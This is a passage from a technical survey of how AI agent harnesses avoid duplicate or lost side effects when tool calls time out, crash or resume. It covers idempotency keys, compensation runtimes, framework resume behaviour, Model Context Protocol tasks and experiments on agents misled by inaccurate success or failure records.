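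Apache Seata's *Alibaba Seata Resolves Idempotence, Dangling, and Empty Rollback Issues in TCC Mode* shows how version 1.5.1 does this. Each service keeps a table with at most one row for each branch of a transaction. A Try begins by inserting a row marked "tried". A Cancel that finds no row inserts one marked "suspended". The database then rejects the late Try's row as a duplicate, and the Try fails without freezing any money. The row and the business change belong to the same local transaction, so a crash can't leave one saved without the other.

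The table also handles repeated cancellations. A second Cancel finds that the first has already released the money, reports success and releases nothing more.

This protection is off by default. The published code may also have a gap. After the marker stops a late Try, the code queues the marker for removal. If the network delivered the same Try twice, nothing would stop a copy that arrived after the removal. Keeping the marker for a fixed time would be safer.

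Databases need similar markers internally. A participant in *Details on TiKV Rollback Records protect_rollback*, a forum discussion of the database TiKV, explains that without a protected rollback record, a late write might succeed after its transaction has been abandoned.

### Reversals in card payments

Card networks constantly deal with lost replies. Many exchange messages in a format called ISO 8583, which includes a reversal, a message that cancels an earlier payment request. PayEx's *REVERSAL ADVICE 1420/1421/1430* lists the reasons a sender can give for a reversal, including a timeout while waiting for a response (code 4021).

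A reversal has to identify a payment whose reply may never have arrived. In Valitor's *Reversals*, the sender repeats the original transaction's message identifier and includes details such as the authorisation code only if it has them. An agent whose charge timed out wouldn't have an authorisation code, because the code comes with the reply.

nsoftware's *ReversalAdvice Method* describes a call that informs the card processor Paymentech that no response arrived and that it should void the original request. If Paymentech reverses the request or can't find it, the sender may submit the payment again. The documentation takes "not found" to mean that the request never reached Paymentech. In the timeline above, the service also finds nothing at second 31, yet the charge commits a minute later. Submitting the payment again is therefore safe only if the processor also refuses an original that arrives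 after its reversal. A developer who relies on reversals should get this promise from the processor as part of the tool contract.

The reply can also arrive late. NCHL's *Responsibility*, part of the rules for a payment switch that connects banks, includes a case where the customer's bank approves a payment in time but the approval reaches the merchant's bank after that bank has stopped waiting. The customer's bank has then approved a sale that the merchant's bank could not complete.

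### When the compensation itself goes wrong

A refund is a write, so it can time out too, leaving the agent unsure whether it went through. If the agent doesn't retry, the customer may never get the money back. If it does, the customer may get two refunds, totaling $2,400. The refund therefore needs its own idempotency key. The service can also link each refund to a particular charge and refuse to return more than the customer paid.

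Retrying may not be enough, because a refund can fail permanently, for example if the customer has closed the account. PayEx expects the sender of a reversal to wait longer after each failed attempt, and after six failed retries, staff at both companies have to intervene. An agent needs a similar limit and somewhere to send the unfinished case.

Compensating is harder still if someone has already acted on the effect. Suppose an agent loads $100 onto the wrong customer's gift card, and the customer spends $60 before anyone notices. Subtracting $100 would leave a balance of minus $60, which the service may not allow. Setting the balance to zero recovers only $40. No compensating action brings back the $60, so someone at the company has to decide whether to ask the customer for it or accept the loss.

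### Recording how to undo a call

The harness often has to prepare for compensation before it makes the change. For example, it can restore the subscription's old end date only if it saved that date.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that automates compensation for database changes. For each change, a proxy between the agent and the database saves the old values of the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows changed, all in one database transaction. After the call succeeds, the proxy adds a compensating action to an undo log. To return to an earlier point in the task, the runtime runs the compensating actions logged since then in reverse order and restores the agent's local files and programs from a snapshot.

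The proxy rejects any request that it can't make compensable. This keeps the agent from doing something it can't undo, but the same rule would also stop a renewal agent from emailing a receipt. The whole system added 3% to completion time on 50 database tasks. The prototype supports only database operations, which are much easier to reverse than most of what agents do.

If a harness records the compensation only after a call succeeds, a lost reply can leave a completed database change with no entry in the undo log. A later rollback could then undo the changes around it but leave that one in place. The harness should instead record the intended compensation before it sends the request, mark it as unconfirmed, and find out whether the request took effect before relying on the compensation.

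Restoring old values can also damage other people's work. Suppose the agent changes a customer's address, a colleague corrects the phone number in the same row, and the agent then rolls back its change. If the proxy restores the entire old row, the correction disappears. Guo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that nobody else changes the data the agent reads or modifies, but that assumption would rarely be true of a company's main customer database.

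SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to multi-agent plans. Guo and colleagues group it with systems that use histories of calls and their dependencies to guide recovery. They note that compensation in such systems requires a suitable way to undo each call and the saved information needed to do it.

### Holding effects back until the task is sound

The harness can avoid some compensations by delaying an action until it has confirmed that the rest of the task worked. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime built around this idea. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies what the tool changes and whether that change can be undone. The runtime then handles each effect according to the adapter.

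| Kind of effect | While the agent works | If the task succeeds | If the agent abandons the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost, such as a hotel booking | The tool runs at once and the agent gets the real reply | The booking stands | The runtime cancels the booking |
| Deferrable, such as a write to a local file | The runtime holds the change | The runtime applies it | The runtime discards it |
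| Irreversible, such as an email | The runtime holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue | The runtime sends it | The runtime discards it |

In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the runtime cancels the other reservations and discards the unsent email. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee.

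The bookings can't wait in the queue because the agent needs their replies to plan the trip. For example, it needs to know whether the hotel has a room. In the renewal, the harness can hold the receipt but not the charge, because the agent shouldn't extend the subscription until it knows the card has been accepted. If the payment service offers a Try step that reserves the money, the agent can find that out before the service takes the $1,200, and the harness can confirm the payment at the end.

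Atomix has to decide when a task is ready to become final. It first seals the transaction, which means that no further calls can join it. It also has to make sure that no earlier work by another agent could still interfere. Each transaction T has a place in a numbered order, e(T), and the runtime keeps a counter called a frontier for every resource r, such as a particular order in a shop. T can become final only if

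frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

The frontier for an order reaches a number only when all lower-numbered transactions that touch that order have finished. If one of them changed something T had read, the runtime abandons T and retries it with the new data. For example, an agent that planned to change a delivery address would have to start over if another agent had just cancelled the order.

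### What Atomix prevented

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the runtime with GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and made each tool call fail with 30% probability. A run counted as clean if it completed the task with no duplicates or leftover effects. In a separate test, they ran 500 workflows that should have ended without sending an email because, for example, a tool had failed or information was outdated.

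| Method | Clean success on 30 tasks | Emails sent wrongly, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Saga with compensation | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

The saga handled emails badly because it had no compensating action to run once an email was sent. Atomix sent none of the 500 unwanted emails, and in a matching test it sent all 500 that it should have. On the customer-service tasks, the difference between Atomix and replaying from a saved state could easily be due to chance. When Mohammadi and colleagues extended that comparison to 114 runs with a 10% fault rate, the gap was still small, at 59% to 54%.

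In another test, the only fault was that 10% of replies were lost after the action had taken effect. Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 43% for the saga and 30% with no protection. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries, Atomix had no advantage, succeeding in 67% of tasks, compared with 70% for the saga and 73% with no protection. With only 30 tasks per method, these figures are imprecise.

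A broader test combined faults, emails and four agents working on the same orders. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs, compared with 62% or 63% for three simpler methods. One of these locked the entire workflow, and another checked for outdated reads before writing. The main argument for Atomix is therefore convenience, since it avoided the waiting and rejected work that these two methods caused. Its adapters also needed about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing methods themselves for a common test harness, so the results don't measure the commercial products that use similar techniques.

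The approach depends entirely on accurate adapters. A version that deliberately did not treat emails as irreversible sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. The runtime cannot discover that a tool called "update_ticket" also emails the customer.

Compensation may also miss an action that commits late. After abandoning a transaction, Atomix retries it under a new number, and several of its adapters include that number in the idempotency key. The new key makes sense if the compensation has removed the first effect. But if the first charge is still on its way when the compensation runs, the service will receive two charges with different keys and may accept both. To prevent this, the adapter would need a cancellation that leaves a marker, so that the service can reject the first charge when it arrives.

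Atomix reports when a compensation fails. In a test where compensations failed 30% of the time, 43 of 600 transactions left something unresolved, and the runtime labelled every one correctly. In a similar set of runs with the labelling switched off, the runtime reported 36 transactions as clean although they were not. An operator who knows about an outstanding refund can arrange it by hand, so these labels may matter as much as the compensations.

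### Checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of an agent's actions so that software can check the task as a whole. An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a password, summarise it, and post the summary to a company chat. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Cordon keeps the message in an outbox, traces it back to the log, and can block it before anyone reads the password.

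Cordon keeps file changes in a private copy of the agent's workspace and discards the copy if the task fails the check. This is a true rollback because nobody outside the task has seen the copy. In 15 trials where an agent had made a mess of its files, work could resume correctly after every rollback. Restoring the files with Git, a common tool for tracking versions, never allowed the work to resume, because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git reset succeeded in 12 trials.

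Chen and colleagues also wrote 45 workflows in which an agent would do something against policy. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows cover the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss some in ordinary use. The workflows also test forbidden actions, not timeouts. Requiring approval for the risky steps raised the average task time from about 26 seconds to 31.

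An email that has been held back can still have an unknown outcome when it is released, because the mail service can accept the message and lose the reply. If a task has two held emails, the first may go out and the second may fail, and Atomix can then only record which one went. Neither runtime can make separate outside services act together unless those services support it.

If Cordon crashes after dispatching an effect, it resends the effect only if there is evidence that the first dispatch didn't complete. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for audit or compensation. For the renewal, the customer might have to wait for a receipt while someone checks the mail service's log, but the charge and the new end date are already in place by then, and a late receipt does little harm.

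## Harness guarantees: what the software around the model should promise

Many of the remedies described so far depend on the harness. It has to keep the original idempotency key and a list of charges with no confirmed outcome, and store both where they will survive a crash. The model can't do this alone, because it has only the information the harness puts in the record.

A harness that sends writes should make seven guarantees, shown here for the renewal.

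| Guarantee | Error it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Save the intended charge before sending it | A restarted harness forgets a charge that may be on its way | Doubt about whether the request went out |
| Keep one key for each intended action | The service treats a retry as a new charge | Duplicates at a service that ignores or has deleted the key |
| Never automatically resend a write unless a repeat is safe | The customer pays twice before the model sees an error | Copies made by the network |
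| Return one of four results: succeeded, failed without effect, still running, or unknown | The model treats an unanswered charge as a failed one | A false reply from the service |
| State whether a timeout ended the work or only the waiting | The agent starts a second copy of a job that is still running | Work that continues on another machine |
| Deliver results that arrive late | The charge stays unresolved after its confirmation arrives | Replies that never arrive |
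| Return saved results on resuming, and don't repeat the actions | A restarted agent charges the customer again | Repeats of an action whose result the harness never saved |

Repeating a request is safe only if it carries a key that the service honours, the write is naturally idempotent, or the first request is guaranteed to have had no effect and never to have one. LIMBO's automatic retries caused so many duplicates because they were sent whether or not any of these conditions held.

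A harness could keep all seven guarantees and still not collect the $1,200, for example if the payment service stayed down.

### Choosing among the four results

Each result needs different evidence.

| Result | Evidence the harness needs | What the model can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The service confirms the charge | Send the receipt |
| Failed without effect | The service guarantees that the charge didn't happen and never will | Correct the request or try again |
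| Still running | The service confirms that it has the request and hasn't finished | Wait and check again |
| Unknown | None of the above | Resend with the original key, check, or ask someone |

The result the harness reports has to cover every request it sent for the action. If a payment request times out and the retry returns a 400 error, the harness shouldn't report "failed without effect", because the first request may have gone through. If the retry succeeds but had no idempotency key, the harness should report the success and add that there may be a second charge.

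A half-finished batch doesn't fit any of the four results, so the harness should report each effect separately. For the renewal, it might report that the charge succeeded and that it is unknown whether the end date changed.

An unknown outcome can also be temporary. If a confirmation arrives after the harness has stopped waiting, the harness should attach it to the original call and show it to the model before the model's next write. Even if the model has already sent a second charge, the late confirmation shows that someone may need to refund one of the charges.

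Under this approach, a harness that knows little about a service will have to label many errors "unknown", including some harmless ones, and the agent will spend time checking them. A more detailed tool contract would reduce these checks. Guessing that an error means failure would also reduce them, but some customers would pay twice.

### A crash at each point

Suppose the harness saves the full charge request and its key to disk, sends the request, waits for the reply, saves the reply, and passes it to the model. It can crash between any two of these steps, and when it restarts, it has only what it saved.

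| When the harness crashes | What it finds on restarting | Charges so far | Total charges if it resends with the saved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving the request | Nothing | None | Nothing to resend, so the model plans the charge again |
| After saving, before sending | A request with no result | None | One |
| After sending, before the service commits | A request with no result | None yet | One |
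| After the service commits, before the reply arrives | A request with no result | One | One |
| After the reply arrives, before saving it | A request with no result | One | One |
| After saving the reply | A request and its result | One | One, because the harness uses the saved reply and sends nothing |

The harness finds the same thing on disk after four of these six crashes. If the service honours the key, resending is right in all four cases. Without a key, resending would leave one charge if the request had never gone out and two if it had gone through.

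The harness could write "sending now" to disk just before it sends the request. This would rule out some of the earlier crashes, but the harness could still crash between writing the note and sending the request.

### The output commit problem

Researchers who study crash recovery call this difficulty the output commit problem. A program can restore its own state from a saved copy, but it can't take back a message it has sent to the outside world. Before sending a message, it therefore has to save enough state that it will still have a record of the message after a restart. For the renewal, this means saving the request before sending it. After a restart, the saved request shows that the harness was going to charge the customer, but not whether it did.

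A short argument shows why the harness can't close this gap alone:

1. A crash just before the request goes out and a crash just after it leave the same information on disk.
2. The restarted harness has only that information, so it follows the same rule in both cases.
3. If the rule is to resend, a customer whose first charge went through pays twice. If the rule is not to resend, a customer whose request never went out doesn't pay.

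Saving a success before sending the request wouldn't solve the problem, because the record would be wrong if the request never left. The service has to either recognise the key when the request is repeated or offer a lookup that shows whether the request has caused a charge and whether it still could.

AWS recommends a similar procedure for agents. Before an action, the software looks for a saved result under the action's key. If it finds one, it returns that result. Otherwise, it runs the action and saves the result. If the software crashes after running the action but before saving the result, it will run the action again on the next attempt. Passing the key to the service that carries out the action prevents this only if the service uses the key to detect repeated requests.

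Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, reproduced the gap by killing a program at three points: before an effect, after the effect but before the framework saved its progress, and after the save. When the program resumed, it duplicated the effect only in the second case, and did so every time.

### What durable execution promises

Durable-execution systems such as Temporal let long-running programs continue after a crash. The program starts again from the beginning but reuses the saved results of finished steps, like the AWS programs described earlier.

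When an agent restarts, its code must make the same decisions it made before. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so the developer has to save the result of each model call and have the restarted agent reuse it. Otherwise the agent might follow a new plan that doesn't match the actions it has already taken.

Temporal calls the steps that contact outside services "activities". Once an activity has reported its result, Temporal doesn't repeat it. But if the computer running the activity charges the customer and crashes before reporting back, Temporal retries the activity by default. A developer can limit it to one attempt, but then a crash before the charge may leave the customer's subscription unpaid. Temporal can ensure that the renewal program continues after a crash, but a retry can charge the customer twice unless the payment service recognises the repeated request.

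Khan tested another such system, DBOS. The test program completed a step with an outside effect, then paused for a person's decision. Khan killed the program during the pause, and a new process continued the run without repeating the effect. A second copy of the decision, sent after the run had finished, did nothing.

This is a good result, but the test didn't cover a crash after a step took effect and before DBOS saved its result, because Khan killed the program after the save. DBOS also took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to the person's decision as the simpler method Khan compared it with, though that delay would hardly matter for an agent that waits hours for a manager.

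### Five frameworks resume in different ways

Agent frameworks often have a built-in way to save a run and resume it later. Khan defines exactly-once effects for these frameworks to mean that, within one branch of a run, each effect happens at most once across any sequence of pauses, crashes and resumes. A separate requirement that the run eventually finishes ensures that the effect happens at all. If a charge commits but its reply is lost, the charge still counts as having happened.

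The frameworks ran short scripted programs without a language model, and an external ledger counted the effects.

| Framework and version | What happened to finished work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not repeated after a planned pause, but repeated after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated or not, depending on how the developer programmed the pause |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated after a restore |
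| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not repeated after a crash in the middle of a step, because the run couldn't resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated after a restore |

LangGraph repeated a finished task even when it had already saved the task's result. Khan's two-task test saved data in five operations, and killing the program after any of the first four made LangGraph repeat completed work. This goes beyond the unavoidable gap, because the framework had the information it needed and didn't use it.

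LlamaIndex's documentation warns developers that code before one kind of pause will run again. CrewAI's documentation promises that its checkpoint feature will resume "without re-running completed work", but in the test the feature ran a completed method again. The program's counter still ended at the correct value, 11, because CrewAI had rebuilt the program's state from the start, but the external ledger recorded the effect twice. If that method had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's state looked correct.

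A developer who moved the renewal agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce double charges without seeing an error. Khan tested particular versions and features, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. Later versions may behave differently. Two other LangGraph faults that users reported in earlier versions no longer occurred in the tested one.

### When several processes resume one run

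Suppose the renewal agent pauses until a manager approves the $1,200 charge. The manager clicks "approve", and a slow connection delivers the approval to two copies of the harness. Both load the paused run while it is still waiting for an answer, so both continue and send the charge.

Khan found that when two processes resumed one paused LangGraph run at the same time, the effect happened twice in all ten trials with each of two databases. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 effects in every trial. Across 400 trials with two to 16 processes, there were 2,628 effects instead of 400. Two processes on separate machines also caused duplicates in all ten trials.

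Duplicates occurred even when the processes started at different times. In one test, four processes resumed a run up to a second apart. When the approved step took two seconds, all four ran it. When the step was almost instantaneous, an average of about 1.1 processes ran it. Other processes could still resume the run while the step was executing, so a slow payment call or a long wait for a model would leave more time for a duplicate.

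Sending the approval again after the run had finished had no effect. A developer who tested only that case would miss the problem.

The harness can prevent these duplicates by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts. A uniqueness constraint lets only one process add the claim. In Khan's first version of this repair, the check ran alongside the approved step, so the losing process got an error only after its effect had happened. Running the check when LangGraph loads the paused run reduced the effects to one in each of the ten trials with each database.

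Khan's software leaves this protection off by default. LangGraph uses the same operation to inspect a paused run and to resume it, so inspecting the run could use up the approval unless the developer marks the operation as an inspection.

AWS's procedure for agents needs a claim for the same reason, and the harness has to save it before the action runs, not with the result. A claim doesn't close the crash gap, because if the process holding it crashes, another process still has to take over and find out whether the charge went through.

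A developer may also resume a run twice on purpose, to return to a pause and try a different answer. When Khan did this in LangGraph, the framework used the first answer again, even if the second was "no". This happened in all 80 live runs with two Claude models. Khan proves that a framework can't handle both accidental repeats and deliberate new branches correctly if nothing in the requests distinguishes them, the same problem as with the two $50 gifts.

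A harness that allows such branches also has to record which calls refer to the same action. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval, and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness relied only on the restored state, it could ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too. In their design, the harness keeps its record of approvals and payments where neither the agent nor a restore can change it. The record can prevent a second authorisation, but the harness still has to find out whether the first payment went through.

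### Commands that outlive their time limit

Coding agents have the same problem with commands on their own machines. Suppose an agent runs a script that renews 500 subscriptions, and the harness limits each command to two minutes. After two minutes, the script has charged 180 customers. The message "Command timed out" could then mean several things.

| What the harness did at two minutes | What may still happen | What happens if the agent runs the script again |
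|---|---|---|
| Stopped waiting | The script keeps charging customers | Two copies charge customers at once |
| Killed the command shell but not the script | The script keeps charging customers | Two copies charge customers at once |
| Killed the shell and the script | The last request may still go through | The new copy starts again with the first customer |
| Moved the script to the background and returned a job identifier | The script keeps charging customers | Two copies run, although the agent could have checked on the first |

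On Linux and macOS, killing a shell, the program that interprets commands, doesn't necessarily kill the programs it started. The harness can put the command and its child processes in one group and kill the whole group, but a program can leave the group. Running the command in a container, an isolated environment that the harness can shut down as a whole, makes it harder for a process to keep running.

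None of these methods stops work on other machines. If a command has started deploying a new version of a program on a cloud service, killing the command leaves the deployment running. The harness can report that it ended the local process, but it should add that the deployment's outcome is unknown.

The output may not show how far the script got, either. Many programs hold output in memory briefly before writing it, and a kill can discard what they haven't written, so the script may have charged more customers after the last one named in the output. To resume safely, the script needs its own saved list of customers and keys.

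For long commands, the harness should usually return a job identifier and let the agent poll, or check repeatedly, until the job has finished. The harness should save the identifier in case it restarts. The operating system's process number is not enough on its own, because the system may later give that number to another process. A script that charges customers may end without having charged all of them, so the agent needs to check the script's results as well as its status.

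### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The Model Context Protocol already covers some of these guarantees. A server can mark a tool with `idempotentHint` to indicate that clients can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the hint defaults to `false`, and clients must not trust it unless they trust the server. The post recommends using hints to inform decisions and enforcing firm guarantees elsewhere. The protocol's July 2026 revision lists no change to these hints.

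A single yes-or-no hint also can't express much of the tool contract, such as how long a service keeps a key or that LIMBO's publishing tool honours keys only on Mastodon. Li recommends that protocols of this kind add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a declared way to check every write, and documented limits on visibility lag and on how long a request can remain in flight.

The Model Context Protocol recommends a time limit on every request. A client may restart its timer when the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum. Restarting the timer reduces unnecessary timeouts on slow jobs, but if a request does time out, the client still doesn't know whether the action completed.

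The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation, even if the connection dropped by accident. The server should then stop work when practical and must send no further messages for that request. If the network fails during the renewal charge, the server may therefore stop halfway through or finish the charge without being able to report it on that connection.

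The July revision also removed the means of resuming a broken stream and receiving missed messages. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, clients must reissue a lost request under a new identifier. That is fine for a search, but the identifier can't serve as an idempotency key for a charge because it changes with each attempt. The harness should therefore put a stable key in the tool's own arguments. If the tool doesn't accept one, the harness should report the outcome as unknown and not resend the charge automatically.

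The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension for long jobs, *Tasks*, which lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier. The client uses this identifier to ask for the status and the eventual result. The server must store the task before sending the identifier, and the client should save the identifier so that it can continue after a crash. The harness can then collect late results, provided that both sides support the extension and the server chooses to create a task.

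The task statuses need some care when the task is a charge.

| Task status | What the harness can report about the charge |
|---|---|
| Working | Still running |
| Input required | Still running, and waiting for an answer |
| Completed | Whatever the returned result supports, since a tool error also counts as completed |
| Failed | Unknown, unless the tool contract rules out a charge |
| Cancelled | Unknown, unless the tool contract rules out a charge |

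A server marks a task as "failed" when a protocol error occurs, and may also do so after the task's storage time runs out. In either case, a charge may still have gone through. A server that accepts a cancellation doesn't have to stop work, and the task may still end as completed. The extension lets clients delete everything they know about a task as soon as they send a cancellation. For a write, a harness should keep that information because it may need it to find out whether the charge went through.

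The extension doesn't help if the server's first reply to a new task is lost. The server creates the task's identifier, so without that reply the harness has no identifier to ask about. An earlier version let clients list tasks. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *Tasks Extension* that the new version removed this feature because servers often had no safe way to tell which tasks belonged to which client.

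A service could avoid this problem by splitting the renewal into two calls. The announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision recommends that tools return identifiers that the model can pass back in later calls. One tool could create an unpaid order and return its number, and another could charge that order at most once. If the first reply went missing, the agent could create another unpaid order without harm. If the second reply went missing, the agent could safely retry the charge with the same order number.

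### Model, harness or tool contract?

Li compared how much the model, the harness and the tool contract each affected duplicates. Li used a statistical model to predict whether an episode would contain a duplicate, then divided its explanatory power among the factors. The next table separates faults that an immediate read can resolve, such as a lost acknowledgement, from those it can't, which are late commits and redelivery. The first two columns of figures come from the main experiment, which used one harness, and the last two come from the experiment with four harnesses.

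| Factor | Main experiment, a read can resolve it | Main experiment, a read can't | Four harnesses, a read can resolve it | Four harnesses, a read can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 42% | 88% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Harness | Not compared | Not compared | 3% | 0% |

A better model helps when a read can show what happened, because it is more likely to check and to use the answer. Otherwise, the result depends mainly on whether the service recognises repeated requests. The exact share attributed to each factor depends on what Li chose to compare. For example, the four-harness experiment used only strong models, which differ less from one another, so the model's share was smaller.

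The harnesses produced nearly the same rates of exactly-once success with any given model. Li didn't test every combination.

| Model | Minimal harness | GitHub Copilot CLI | Hermes | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77% | Not tested | Not tested | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 74% | 72% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 69% | 66% | Not tested |

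Harness design may still matter despite these figures. Li limited the harnesses to the same tools where possible and gave them the same instructions, which removed some of their differences. None of them added keys automatically in this comparison. Adding automatic retries to the minimal harness reduced success by more than any gap in the table. The three production harnesses performed alike, but a harness that kept more or fewer of the seven guarantees could perform quite differently.

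Li also measured how much improving the software on the agent's side could help without changing the services. The guard in the next table is the one from the earlier test of idempotency keys. It also blocks repeats it can't check.

| Help given to the agent | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code 1.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Five sentences of advice in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% |
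| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Guard that knows the true current state | 82% | 82% | 81% | 74% |
| Reference policy that also sees requests in flight | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

The guard brought the weakest model up to the level of the others, and the advice achieved about half of that gain. Neither made much difference for the stronger models. No real harness could match the reference policy, so its 87% average is a ceiling for software on the agent's side. A developer who needs a better result has to change the service or choose another one.

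The guard also made GPT-6 Sol less cautious. It notified the model that it would check before allowing an identical retry. Under late commits, the model asked the operator in only 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in flight, so duplicates under late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

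Li suggests that the harness attach keys without telling the model, or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. For the renewal, the message could read, "No reply arrived within 30 seconds. The $1,200 charge may have gone through or may still do so. An empty list of charges does not rule out either possibility."

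## Whether the agent's record and reports match the world

When the harness reports that a charge "may have gone through", the model starts with accurate information. It can still turn "may have" into "did" or "didn't" when it plans its next step, summarises its work for another agent, or tells someone what happened.

### What makes a record accurate

An agent's record is accurate if the evidence supports every entry and every open question stays marked as open. An entry can fail this test and still be true. If the harness writes "the charge failed" after a timeout, the entry is unsupported even if the charge did fail, because a timeout doesn't show whether the charge went through.

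A good record is complete as well as accurate, because one with every entry marked "unknown" would be accurate but useless. A complete record includes what the evidence establishes.

| Entry about the $1,200 charge | Accurate? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| "The charge failed", after a timeout | No | No |
| "There is no charge", after an empty list | No | No |
| "Unknown", after the service confirmed the charge | Yes | No |
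| "Sent at 14:02, no reply after 30 seconds, list of charges empty at 14:03, outcome unknown" | Yes | Yes |

The last entry includes times, so it stays accurate as the world changes. If the charge commits at 14:04, it's still true that the list was empty at 14:03.

Even an accurate and complete record can leave out something that happened, such as the second charge after a redelivery.

### Revising a belief about an action

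Researchers studied agents with mistaken beliefs about their own actions long before language models. *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (Delgrande and Levesque, 2012) describes an agent that tries to paint an object red. The action fails, but the agent believes the object is red until it looks.

In their theory, the agent keeps a set of possible histories and ranks each one, with lower numbers for more plausible ones. The agent believes whatever is true in all the histories ranked 0. Suppose the renewal agent sends the charge, which either goes through or does nothing, and then reads the list of charges.

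| Possible history | Rank after sending the charge | Rank after an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| The charge went through | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing happened | 1 | 0 |

At first the agent believes the charge worked, because the theory ranks the intended action as most plausible. The empty list contradicts this, so the most plausible history that fits the list moves to rank 0. The history in which the charge worked drops below every history that fits, but the agent keeps it, so it can return to rank 0 if an operator later confirms the charge.

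The theory can also represent an unknown outcome by giving both histories rank 0. The agent then believes neither that the charge exists nor that it doesn't. Delgrande and Levesque use this approach for an object whose colour the agent hasn't yet seen, and it would suit a timeout better than assuming success.

Two of Delgrande and Levesque's assumptions cause trouble for the renewal agent. The first is that looking always reveals the true state. If the charge was missing from an out-of-date list, an agent that followed the theory would conclude that the charge had not been made. *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2021) extends the approach to sensors that sometimes give wrong results. The second assumption is that newer information overrides older information. If the agent saw the charge in the list and then read in a summary that it had failed, it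 would believe the summary. Delgrande and Levesque note that a designer can change this, for example by always ranking what the agent observed above what it was told.

Their 2012 theory also leaves events outside the agent's control to future work. A late commit is much like such an event.

A language model has no explicit ranked list of what might have happened. If its record says only "the charge failed", the possibility that the charge went through is lost unless the model thinks of it again.

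### Success and failure messages that are wrong

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the record is wrong. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests in simulated everyday apps. The researchers froze each task right after the agent's first successful change to the apps' data.

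They then made four versions of each frozen task. The record contained either the original success message or a failure message, and the database either included the change or didn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each took over and made two attempts to finish every version of 65 tasks, for 1,040 attempts in all. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model completed the whole task.

| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
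|---|---|---|
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change absent from the database | 28% | 45% |

When the message was true, the models did about equally well whether or not the change was there. Compared with true messages, false failure messages lowered performance by about 10 percentage points and false success messages lowered it by about 17.

When the record falsely reported success, the models sent the request again in 53% of attempts, compared with 10% when the success was real. They had apparently often detected that the change was missing, but they still completed fewer tasks than when the record correctly reported the failure.

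A false failure message can also lead to duplicate rows. In 40 of the tasks, the original change added a row to the database. When the row had been added but the record showed a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of attempts, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed success. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19% and 11%.

The failure message read, "The operation did not take effect; no application data was changed." That is much stronger than a timeout, which leaves open whether the operation took effect. The experiment is therefore a good test of a harness that reports unknown outcomes as failures, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to a message that the outcome was unknown, which would have given them more reason to check.

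Some of the success messages also included an identifier, such as the number of a new email draft, that could help with later steps. Part of the benefit of a true success message may come from this extra information rather than from its truth.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. For seven of the eight models, success messages helped more when the change was present than when it was absent, though the evidence for GPT-5 was weaker. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its attempts regardless of the message. The researchers created all of these mismatches on purpose, so the results don't indicate how often a record is wrong in ordinary use. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that reported success had taken effect.

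### Correcting a history or tidying it

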